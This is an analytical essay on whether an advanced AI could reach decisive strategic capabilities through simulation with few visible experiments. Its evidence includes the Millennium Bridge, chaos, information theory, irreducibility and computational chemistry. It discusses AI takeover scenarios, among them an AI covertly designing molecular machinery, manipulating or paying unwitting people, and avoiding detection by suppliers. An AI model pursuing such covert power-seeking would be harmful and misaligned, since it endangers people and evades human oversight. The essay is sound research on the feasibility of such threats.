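# How far simulation can replace real-world data in reaching dangerous strategic capabilities

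## What the question is and what real-world data supply

Simulation means computing how a system would behave from a model of it, instead of observing the system. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using computer simulation just after the Second World War, and most of the sciences have since followed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). From early on, part of the appeal was that calculations might replace experiments. The mathematician John von Neumann noted that physicists were running many difficult experiments only to learn facts that they should, in principle, have been able to derive from theory. Simulations later replaced some of those experiments.

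AI safety has taken up the question of how far simulation can replace real-world data. Some accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an advanced AI could work out a decisive weapon, technology or strategy mostly by computation, with few experiments that anyone would see.

### The claim and its denial

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known concrete example of the assumption in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a "list of lethalities". He imagines an AI that designs molecular machinery by computation, orders the ingredients from commercial suppliers, and gets them assembled by persuading or paying someone who doesn't know who the customer is. In his scenario, the machinery works with almost no trials.

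A computational physicist responded to this scenario by arguing that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to use them in a finite amount of computing time. Practical calculations rely on approximations whose errors accumulate from one stage of a plan to the next, so such plans cannot be computed in practice without a good deal of experiment. The physicist left open whether some other route to world domination might be computable.

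If an AI can compute a whole plan, a dangerous capability could go from idea to working device in days or weeks. If it can't, someone has to find a laboratory, hire people, ship samples and wait for results, and each round of experiments gives suppliers and colleagues another chance to notice something odd. Yudkowsky accepts this risk of detection. He writes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at an act on that scale, because people would see the failures.

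The answer also matters to governments. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists first the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a capability for finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, warn that the mere expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race between states. States have much less reason to expect that advantage if the weapon needs years of testing after the AI has designed it.

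Few people have tried to find out. The research group Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes picking one technology, stating explicit assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long the work would take. Epoch could name only one public example, a study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

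### Terms

Real-world data are measurements or observations of the actual system, whether made now or fifty years ago. Simulator output is not real-world data, however realistic it looks, though most simulators contain some real-world data in the form of measured constants.

A decisive strategic capability is one that would let its holder overpower or coerce all rivals. The term is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority large enough for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be a higher bar than destruction. Because decisiveness depends on the rivals, a simulation meant to establish it has to model them and their responses as well as the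 device.

Validation means checking a model against observations of the system it represents. Engineers distinguish it from verification, which checks that the code and equations do what their designers specified. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation a little more loosely, allowing modellers to use a more detailed simulation as the reference. The stricter definition is more useful here because two simulations can share a mistake. NASA also defines a "domain of validation", the range of inputs over which a model's responses compare well with the reference. A model will usually still produce numbers outside that range, and a technology that nobody has built is quite likely to lie outside it.

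Predictive validity is how well a model's outputs match what later happens in the world. A good fit to past data is weaker evidence of it than it looks, because modellers routinely adjust parameters until the fit is good, which NASA calls calibration. The standard of success also depends on how the model is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a detailed numerical prediction about one system may call for stricter standards than a claim about how systems of that kind generally behave. It also notes that modellers validate simulations by comparing output with observations, but tend to use simulation where observations are scarce.

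### Four things that data supply

London's Millennium Bridge illustrates what measurements contribute. When the footbridge opened on 10 June 2000, up to 2,000 people were on it at any one time, and it swung sideways. Arup's *Millennium Bridge, London* gives the movement as up to 100 millimetres either way. Some people had to hold on to the balustrades, and the bridge closed two days later.

Two independent teams at the engineering firm Arup had analysed the bridge's design, and a second firm, Mott MacDonald, had made its own analysis. None of them predicted the sway. *Introducing the Millennium Bridge* reports that when the engineers reviewed their work, they found that the bridge was otherwise moving much as the model had predicted.

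What the model lacked was one of the **governing laws**. Engineers understood cables and decks very well. Nobody had established how hard a walking person pushes sideways on a deck that is already moving. In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup explain that a few descriptions of the effect existed and that none put a number on the force. So Arup had people walk on moving surfaces in two university laboratories, and then put crowds on the bridge itself, beginning with 100 people that July. Accelerometers recorded the motion. The relation that came out was

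F = K × V

where F is the average sideways force from one walker, V is the sideways velocity of the bridge, and K is a constant. More computing time on the original model would not have produced this line, because the model had no term for it.

Data also supply the **values of parameters**, here K and the bridge's own damping, c. In a simplified calculation that ignores where along the span people stand, damping resists the motion with a force cV, and a crowd of N walkers pushes the other way with a force NKV. The net resistance is therefore (c − NK)V, which reaches zero when N = c/K. With fewer walkers the bridge hardly moves, but with more, its swings grow until people can no longer walk normally. If K is twice what an engineer assumed, the safe crowd is half the size the engineer calculated. Because of this threshold, the bridge's good behaviour under a light crowd did not show how it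 would behave under a heavy one.

A relation can be right even when the explanation for it is doubtful. Arup's engineers thought that walkers fell into step with the bridge and that this caused the sway. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) reviewed reports from some 30 bridges and argued that falling into step is a consequence of the instability. Walkers who are out of step still feed energy into the motion on average, simply by keeping their balance. Their formula for the critical number of walkers has the same form as c/K. Arup's dampers still worked because Arup had sized them from a measured force.

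Real-world data also supply the **present state of the particular target**. The same law and the same K give different answers for different structures. The centre span swayed at 0.49 cycles per second and the south span at 0.77; the north span, whose frequency was 1.05, swayed less often. On one Saturday in London, the crowd peaked at 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre, a figure no one could derive from mechanics. Strategic targets such as a rival's defences or a commander's intentions are harder to observe than a bridge, because they change from month to month and their owners try to hide them.

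Finally, data give a **check on error**. Three analyses of the Millennium Bridge agreed but shared the same omission, so their agreement showed little beyond careful arithmetic. When Arup repaired the bridge, its engineers simulated the dampers before installing them, but also tested the repair afterwards by having 2,000 people walk across.

The engineers still relied on computation for much of that repair. Once they had the force law, they calculated that fixing the bridge by stiffening it would mean roughly tripling its lowest sideways frequency. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the bridge would have needed to be at least nine times as stiff, and they dropped the idea without building anything.

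### No new data, fewer experiments, or data already on record

Arguments about simulation often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

One view is that a designer needs no new data, because the whole design can be computed and the first version anyone builds will work. *AGI Ruin* comes close to claiming this. People sometimes defend the view with cases of successful foresight, some of them good. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. But Tsiolkovsky had shown only that such a rocket was possible. The one that flew in 1944 came out of years of test firings, many of which failed.

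A more modest claim is that simulation reduces the number of experiments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now argue something like this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they grant that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. They then argue that the real constraint is looser than this, because better thinking can reduce the time spent on experiments. A clever enough reasoner can find a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. In *Nanotechnology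 and Protein Synthesis*, also in the supplement, they conclude that physical testing probably would not hinder a superintelligence much.

Engineers make this trade all the time, but the supplement gives only examples, not estimates, of how much they gain from it. One example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years and finished two years early. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, so the project shows that able people can clear a bottleneck, but it still took them thirteen years. Running fewer experiments also doesn't guarantee secrecy, because even a single experiment can be hard to miss, such as having two thousand people walk across a bridge.

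The remaining claim is that a good enough reasoner needs only the data already on record. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity. Astronomers tested the theory against new observations at the 1919 solar eclipse, but Yudkowsky and Soares say careful thinkers could already tell that Einstein was right, because his theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. That may be so, but the same drift had earlier misled Urbain Le Verrier, a very able astronomer. He had correctly inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and he explained Mercury's drift in the same way, by an unseen planet called Vulcan. Astronomers needed further observations to establish that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

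The Millennium Bridge falls somewhere in between. Belykh and colleagues found reports of crowds making bridges sway sideways going back to 1972, and someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge doing so in 1975. A diligent reader of that record could have known to worry. It is harder to say whether a much better reasoner could have worked out K from it. The formula N = c/K suggests a way, if the damping of one older bridge and the size of the crowd when it began to sway were known, but Arup's engineers found no usable figure for the force.

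When old data are enough, simulation still depends on measurements that someone made earlier, and those measurements don't help anyone who lacks access to them. A state that has stopped testing a weapon may be able to rely on its archive of test data, but a newcomer with the same computers has nothing comparable.

No single kind of evidence covers all three claims. Mathematical results can rule out exact solutions to some problems while leaving open how good an approximation might be. Chemistry benchmarks measure accuracy mostly on molecules that have already been studied closely, and blind tests, which remove hindsight, are limited to questions a laboratory can settle. Robots that learn in a simulator depend on people having measured the relevant physics well enough to write the simulator. The nuclear powers that gave up explosive tests had already carried out a great many. Wars are few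 and unlike one another, so wargames can be compared with only a handful of cases. Forecasts from agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules, mostly concern things like epidemics and markets, where nobody is trying to defeat the forecaster. Studies that compare simulated people with real ones generally use answers to surveys and experiments, which are very different from decisions in a crisis. Expert judgement about takeover scenarios addresses the claim itself but can't be scored against outcomes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from humans and from AI systems weaker than the one Yudkowsky has in mind, so it bears most directly on what the problems require and only indirectly on what a far better reasoner could do with them.

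## Theoretical limits on what computation can replace

Mathematics limits what simulation can do, however able the reasoner is. Small measurement errors can grow until they make a forecast useless. Existing data may not contain the answer. There may be no way to predict some processes without simulating every step, and a search that relies on a faulty simulator tends to find solutions that exploit the simulator's errors. How much these limits matter depends largely on whether a designer can avoid situations where they apply.

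### Sensitivity to starting conditions

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. An initial error δ₀ grows after a time t to roughly δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

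T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

When errors grow exponentially, even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only modestly. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely allows about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and extends the forecast by about 20 days. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, call these "logarithmic returns". They argue that any intelligence would face this limit on prediction, because heat and quantum effects leave some uncertainty in every measurement.

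AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* considers a ball bouncing among three round disks of radius R = 2 cm that stand L = 5 cm apart. If the ball is off course by a small distance d, it hits a point on the disk where the surface direction differs by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error is at least (2L/R)d, or 5d. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to miss a disk. Aiming 1,000 times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

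Weather forecasters deal with chaos by constantly making new observations. They combine the latest measurements with the previous forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, then start a new simulation from that estimate to replace the old one before its errors grow too large. Without these updates, according to Heninger and Johnson, a simulation does worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local climate.

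Better instruments would extend that period, but by less than the formula suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the traditional two-week limit to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, tenfold better measurements would add more than 16 days. But they also cite a 2019 estimate that a tenfold improvement would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to only about 15 days in total. The formula overestimates the gain because it treats λ as a constant. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, show that in physics-based models the smallest errors grow fastest, by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each further gain in precision therefore adds less time than the one before.

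Vonich and Hakim's experiment challenges the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting state of 732 forecasts from 2020 until each forecast matched the weather that had followed. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and in a subset that they adjusted over a longer period, some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But they needed the record of the weather that followed to find these starting states, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. When they gave the 732 adjusted states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement was never more than 21 per cent, so some of the adjustments must have been cancelling GraphCast's own faults.

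*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* answers the chaos argument by noting that humans can't predict chaotic systems either, yet have still planned and built a great deal. Chaos would hold an AI to roughly human levels only if people had already found nearly all the regularity in the world, which nobody has shown. The essay adds that people can sometimes control a system they can't predict. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. Averages may also remain predictable when individual paths do not, although Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. The reply is convincing for devices, since their makers choose the operating conditions, but less so for a plan that depends on how one particular government will react three months from now.

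### Missing information and rival models

An AI that has read a physics textbook knows the laws that govern a lock, a laboratory and a human brain, but not what state any of them is in. The computational physicist who answered Yudkowsky's scenario illustrates this by asking whether an AI could guess an employee's password at the first attempt, using only the log of a week's chat with that employee. The password has up to ten characters and keeps the AI off the internet. Lower-case letters and digits alone allow nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ passwords, but the AI can do far better than chance, because people choose memorable ones and it can infer the employee's language and probable age from the log.

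Now suppose the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. A previous owner named the cat before the employee's parents adopted it. A week of conversation contains practically nothing about that person's taste in names, so the AI can do little better than try the most popular cat name.

Information theory makes the point exact. Let X be the unknown fact, D the data, and f(D) anything that one computes from the data. Then

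I(X; f(D)) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Computing can bring out information that is buried in the data, but it can't add any. For the cat's name, the right-hand side is close to zero. The same is true of a block of silicon, whose electrical behaviour depends partly on impurities that somebody has to measure.

Critics of the password example replied that a capable AI would look for a flaw in the software instead of guessing. That is a fair point about passwords, but probing a computer system means observing it, so the AI would be collecting new data. Online, such observations can be easy to make and hard to notice, so missing information is less of an obstacle in cyber operations than in work that requires samples or site visits.

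Data can also be insufficient to choose between models that explain them equally well. By Bayes' rule, data D multiply the odds of model A against model B by the ratio P(D|A)/P(D|B). If both models give the data the same probability, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same however long the computer runs.

The formula for the Millennium Bridge, N = c/K, gives an example. Suppose we know only that another bridge began to sway when 100 people were on it. One engineer believes that the damping c is 1 and the force constant K is 0.01, in suitable units. A colleague believes that they are 2 and 0.02. Both pairs of values fit the record exactly. If the owner then installs dampers that add 1 to c, the first engineer expects the bridge to carry 200 people before it sways, and the colleague expects 150. Further study of the old record can't show which engineer is right, but somebody could find out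 quickly by pushing the empty bridge and timing how fast the motion dies away.

Weather researchers face a harder version of this problem. Errors in GraphCast's forecasts could come from a wrong starting state or from faults in the model. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, corrected only the starting state, then only the model, then both in varying proportions. The forecasts improved by similar amounts each time, so the quality of the fit did not show which had been wrong. They then added a second model, Pangu-Weather, and accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64 to 10 per cent, which suggests that the accepted changes were closer to genuine corrections.

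They did this without any new observations, so it counts against a strict version of the argument. An added assumption broke the tie, namely that a real correction should help any good model. The assumption is sensible but not foolproof, because both models learned from the same reconstruction of past weather and the check would miss any mistake they share.

A more ambitious reply is that the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is rarely exactly 1. If a hundred independent clues each favour the right model by only 1.1 to 1, together they favour it by about 14,000 to 1. A reasoner more patient and less error-prone than a human could perhaps become nearly certain from evidence that looks like noise. One defender of this view compares the sceptics to someone in the 1500s insisting that nobody would ever know what the sun is made of because nobody could go there and take a sample, when sunlight already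 contained that information.

The comparison is a good one, but identifying the elements in the sun also required new measurements. Scientists had to build spectroscopes and compare sunlight with the light of known elements in the laboratory, and nobody in the 1500s had such measurements. The evidence must also be independent, since a hundred results from one faulty instrument provide little more evidence than one. Ordinary data contain almost no evidence on some questions, which is why physicists build accelerators to study matter at very high energies.

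### Computational irreducibility

Even someone who knew a system's laws and starting state exactly might be unable to work out the result in time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram studies this possibility with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Some rules produce plain stripes, while one called rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random.

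In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram treats everything that happens in nature as a computation. He holds that the computations a human or an AI could use to predict a complicated system are at most as sophisticated as the system's own. In general, then, predicting the system's state at step 1,000 takes about as much computation as the system used to reach it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and he concludes that AI will never completely "solve science".

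He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then gave it the first half of new patterns and had it predict the rest. It predicted simple behaviour well, but its predictions of complicated behaviour were often vaguely right and wrong in the details, and once a prediction went slightly wrong it kept getting worse. This is weak evidence for a hard limit, since a small network can miss a shortcut that exists.

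The general argument isn't a proof either, because its main premise, which Wolfram calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is a hypothesis. Irreducibility was also vaguely defined for a long time. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) states that the intuitive definition "lacks for robustness", and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) is a later attempt at a better one.

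Irreducibility concerns how much computation a prediction takes rather than whether it needs data. If the rules are known, a large enough computer can run an irreducible process from beginning to end without experiments. Experiments become useful when the real system is faster than its simulation. This is often true of molecules, because the computation needed to solve the Schrödinger equation exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Making the molecule and measuring it may then be the fastest way to get the answer.

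Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, things that can be worked out with limited effort. These help a designer only if they include what the designer needs to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, give grounds for optimism. They grouped neighbouring cells of an automaton into blocks, looked at the blocks only at intervals, and searched for a simpler rule that governed them. They found such rules for automata in every one of Wolfram's classes, and some systems that were irreducible in detail became predictable at the coarser level. Predictions at that level are often enough, because people seldom want to know the colour of every cell. But according to the 2013 paper, rule 30 seems impossible to simplify in this way.

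Weather forecasting shows that estimates of how much data a task needs can be far too pessimistic. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures, although researchers once calculated that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day almost identical to today, which neural networks don't need. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that leaving out detail also helps, because the models learn the average effect of small, fast motions without having to track them. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour at a time and so has to follow much more of the detail.

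*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models, which are learned shortcuts of this kind, and found that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Anyone relying on such a model could easily overestimate how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also list the inability to forecast unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. This weakness matters for anyone hoping to use learned shortcuts to design something that nobody has built before.

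### Searching with a flawed simulator

Designers often use a simulator to score many candidates and then build the one with the best score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen candidate tends to fall short of its score, even when the scores are right on average. Each score is the candidate's true value plus an error, and the top-scoring candidate is likely to be one with a large, favourable error.

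The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose that N candidates are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for how far the largest of N such errors lies above zero on average, in standard deviations:

(0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

With three candidates, the top score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations. The figure rises to 2.0 with 30 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million. A score 4.9 standard deviations better than expected would be impressive if only one design had been scored, because chance alone produces such a result about once in two million attempts. In a search through a million designs, the best score will be about that high by chance.

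The overestimate shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler calculated that for three options it is 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. They originally published the first figure as 0.22 because of an error in their simulation model, as their *Correction to* the paper (2007) explains.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate also tends to favour options whose estimates have larger errors. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in estimating them had a standard deviation of 50. When titotal made the errors four times as large for half of the charities, which were no better on average than the rest, one of that half had the highest estimate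 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A search with a simulator is prone to the same bias. Simulators tend to be least accurate outside the range in which they have been validated, so the designs that look best will tend to be unfamiliar ones. In a related problem, robots can learn to exploit the errors of their simulators.

The usual remedy is to pull each score V back towards a prior guess μ:

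v = αV + (1 − α)μ, with α = 1/(1 + (σ_error/σ_true)²)

Here σ_error is the spread of the errors and σ_true the spread of the true values. α is 0.8 for titotal's more reliable estimates and 0.2 for the uncertain ones.

The same formula shows that searching with a poor simulator can still be worthwhile. With titotal's figures and a prior guess of zero, the top-scoring of 30 candidates has an average true value of about 180 if the scores are reliable and about 90 if they are unreliable. Searching a million candidates with the unreliable scores raises that average to about 220. More computing power can therefore make up for a bad simulator, but it requires searching tens of thousands of times as many designs. The winning design is a good candidate for testing, though its score of nearly 1,100 greatly overstates how well it will perform.

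A careful designer would apply the correction and expect 220. But the correction requires knowing σ_error, and the straightforward way to estimate that is to compare the simulator's past predictions with real results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when only winners are considered. Errors shared by all the candidates do less harm to the choice of design. If a simulator overrates every design by the same amount, its ranking is still correct, although the first device built will fall short of its forecast.

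### Choosing predictable designs

The limits discussed so far concern systems that somebody has to accept as they are, but a designer has more freedom. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable AI would come up with plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Proofs that a problem is hard in general don't rule this out, because particular cases can still be easy. For example, there is no known fast method for finding the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but many particular maps are easy, and a route slightly longer than the shortest is usually good enough.

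Eric Drexler, the engineer whose ideas about molecular manufacturing lie behind Yudkowsky's scenario, gives the example of a water pipe. Nobody can predict the turbulence inside it, yet water comes out of the tap. Engineers also allow for what they don't know by building in extra strength, as they did with bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses. Expert pinball players similarly catch the ball on a flipper and send it up the same ramp again and again, keeping it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

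This is the best general answer to the theoretical limits, and it is probably right for many devices, but it doesn't remove the need for data. Drexler notes that no one calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from physical law. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks. Designers can predict how steel will behave because people have tested so much of it. No such tables would exist for a new kind of molecular machine, and one critic of the one-shot scenario expects that finding reliable parts would take a great deal of laboratory work.

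A safety margin also covers only the failures that its designer anticipated. The Millennium Bridge could easily carry the weight of its crowd, but that extra strength did not help against a sideways force that the model left out. If the design won a search over a million candidates, the margin may have to absorb most of those 4.9 standard deviations before it protects against anything else.

### When an opponent can adapt

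The case for robust design is weaker against rivals because they, unlike the turbulence in a pipe, respond to what the designer does. Pinball makers seem to have responded to expert players in this way. Some ramps release extra balls after repeated use, and AI Impacts guesses that the designers wanted to make expert play chaotic again.

Suppose a weapon works in nine out of ten conditions. If nature picks the condition at random, the weapon succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If an opponent knows the weakness and can create the tenth condition at will, the weapon never succeeds. The designer needs good average performance when conditions are random, but against such an opponent the weapon must perform well in the worst condition the opponent can create. A safety margin then helps only if it covers that condition. The opponent can also conceal information or change it, for example by resetting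 a password after a suspicious email.

How much this matters depends on which part of the plan the opponent can influence. A defender can't alter the physics of a nuclear explosion, but may be able to stop the weapon from reaching its target. Robust design is therefore better at ensuring that a device works than at ensuring that it has the strategic effect its owner wants.

Plans that rely on people face a similar difficulty. Heninger and Johnson suggest that some human behaviour may be inherently unpredictable, which would make manipulation harder. A planner who needs only one person to cooperate could try to get round this by approaching many. If each of 300 people has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. But if each also has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one person reports it is also 95 per cent.

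A stronger player can still win without foreseeing every response. A reader of the physicist's essay remarked that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, doesn't play perfect chess, but an ordinary player should still expect to lose to him. Carlsen doesn't need to know his opponent's next move if he can reach positions in which most replies are bad. The example counts strongly against the idea that a plan must be exactly computable to succeed. It is a weaker guide to conflict between states, because both chess players can see the whole board and neither can change the rules.

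An opponent also needs time to adapt, so an attacker who moves quickly and without warning faces the defences as they stand. The problem then resembles ordinary engineering, where the target is fixed. But to preserve surprise, the attacker has to give up open trials against the real defences, and so learns how they respond only once the attack has begun.

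## Benchmarks of accuracy and cost in computational chemistry

Chemistry is one of the most favourable cases for replacing experiments with computation, because a molecule does not adapt to the person studying it and physicists have known the equation that governs its electrons since 1926. Yudkowsky's scenario also depends on chemistry, because his imagined AI designs molecular machinery.

### The cost of an exact solution

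The solution to the Schrödinger equation is called the wavefunction. It gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the others are, and a program can't deal with them one at a time.

If a program divides space into K points in each of three directions, one electron has K³ possible positions and N electrons have K^(3N) joint arrangements. The computational physicist who answered Yudkowsky's scenario gives the example of salt, which has 28 electrons. With just 10 points in each direction, its wavefunction has 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the number of values by 1,000, so a computer 1,000 times as powerful could handle only one more.

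Chemists have much better ways than a grid to represent a wavefunction, but the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*).

### Cheaper methods

In practice, chemists solve easier problems. Of their methods, a force field takes the least computation. It treats atoms as balls joined by springs and leaves out the electrons. Its constants come from measurements or from quantum calculations. A force field can handle millions of atoms, but the standard kind can't describe bonds forming or breaking.

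Density functional theory (DFT) keeps the electrons but replaces their wavefunction with their density, which is a single number at each point in space however many electrons there are. On the grid above, that means 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. In principle, the density determines the lowest energy exactly. But nobody knows the exact form of one part of the formula, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler ways in which electrons avoid each other. Users choose among hundreds of approximations to it. Semi-local functionals, which need less computation than the others, use only the density and related quantities at or very near each point.

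Hybrid functionals are usually more accurate. They mix in a quantity called exact exchange, which takes longer to calculate:

E_xc = a E_x(exact) + (1 − a) E_x(approximate) + E_c

Here E_x and E_c are the exchange and correlation energies, and a is a fraction between 0 and 1. The best value of a varies between systems. In *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a hydrogen nucleus hopping within malonaldehyde, a small organic molecule. They tested three functionals, with a set to 0, 0.25 and 1, and the best had an error of 1.23 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) in the energy barrier. Setting a to 0.455 cut the error to 0.05 kcal/mol, but they found that value by first calculating the barrier with a more accurate method.

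That method was CCSD(T), a form of coupled cluster theory. It starts from a simple picture in which each electron has its own orbital, then adds corrections for electrons jumping to other orbitals singly, in pairs and (approximately) in threes. It is very accurate when the simple picture is nearly right.

The table shows how quickly the cost of each method grows with the size of the system, N.

| Method | Growth in cost | Cost of doubling the size | Increase in size from 1,000 times the computing power |
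|---|---|---|---|
| Force field | about N | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| DFT, semi-local functional | N³ | 8 times | 10 times |
| DFT, hybrid functional | N⁴ | 16 times | 5.6 times |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times | 2.7 times |
| Exact solution on the grid | 1,000^N | squares the cost | one more electron |

If a CCSD(T) calculation takes an hour for one molecule, it takes more than five days for a molecule twice as large and nearly two years for one four times as large. These times assume the method's formal growth rate, but programmers have found many shortcuts. Two methods with the same growth rate can also differ greatly in speed.

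### How much accuracy chemistry needs

Chemists usually aim for "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kcal/mol or less. They need errors this small because a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier. The rate is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the barrier, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. An error of δ in the calculated barrier therefore makes the rate wrong by a factor of e^(δ/RT).

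At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the calculated rate about 5-fold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 150-fold. If a chemist calculates that a reaction will take a day, it might really take five hours or five days with the smaller error, and ten minutes or five months with the larger one.

Most commonly used functionals have errors well above 1 kcal/mol for many kinds of reaction. According to Luise and colleagues, computer screening therefore often passes too many candidate molecules to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. Screening still saves many experiments, because the alternative is to make and test every candidate.

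### Band gaps

The physicist's main example of the limits of computation is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. The physicist asks how long a computer would take to find the band gap of any new material to within 1 per cent, and compares two methods. The local density approximation (LDA) is the simplest functional in DFT and treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas. GW is more accurate and calculates how the other electrons screen each electron's charge. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, the times grow as follows.

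| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

GW is slower even for small systems, but the example includes only the difference in how the two methods' computing requirements grow with system size. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GW takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as an ordinary semi-local calculation.

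No practical method can yet calculate the band gap of every material to within 1 per cent, however much computing time is available. In *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) compared four versions of GW with measured band gaps. They used several million processor hours and restricted the three most demanding versions to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. Even so, the most elaborate version gave results for only 101 of 171 materials. Its average error was about 0.3 electronvolts (eV), whereas LDA gives gaps that are about 50 per cent too small. For a typical gap of 2.2 eV, a 1 per cent error would be about 0.02 eV.

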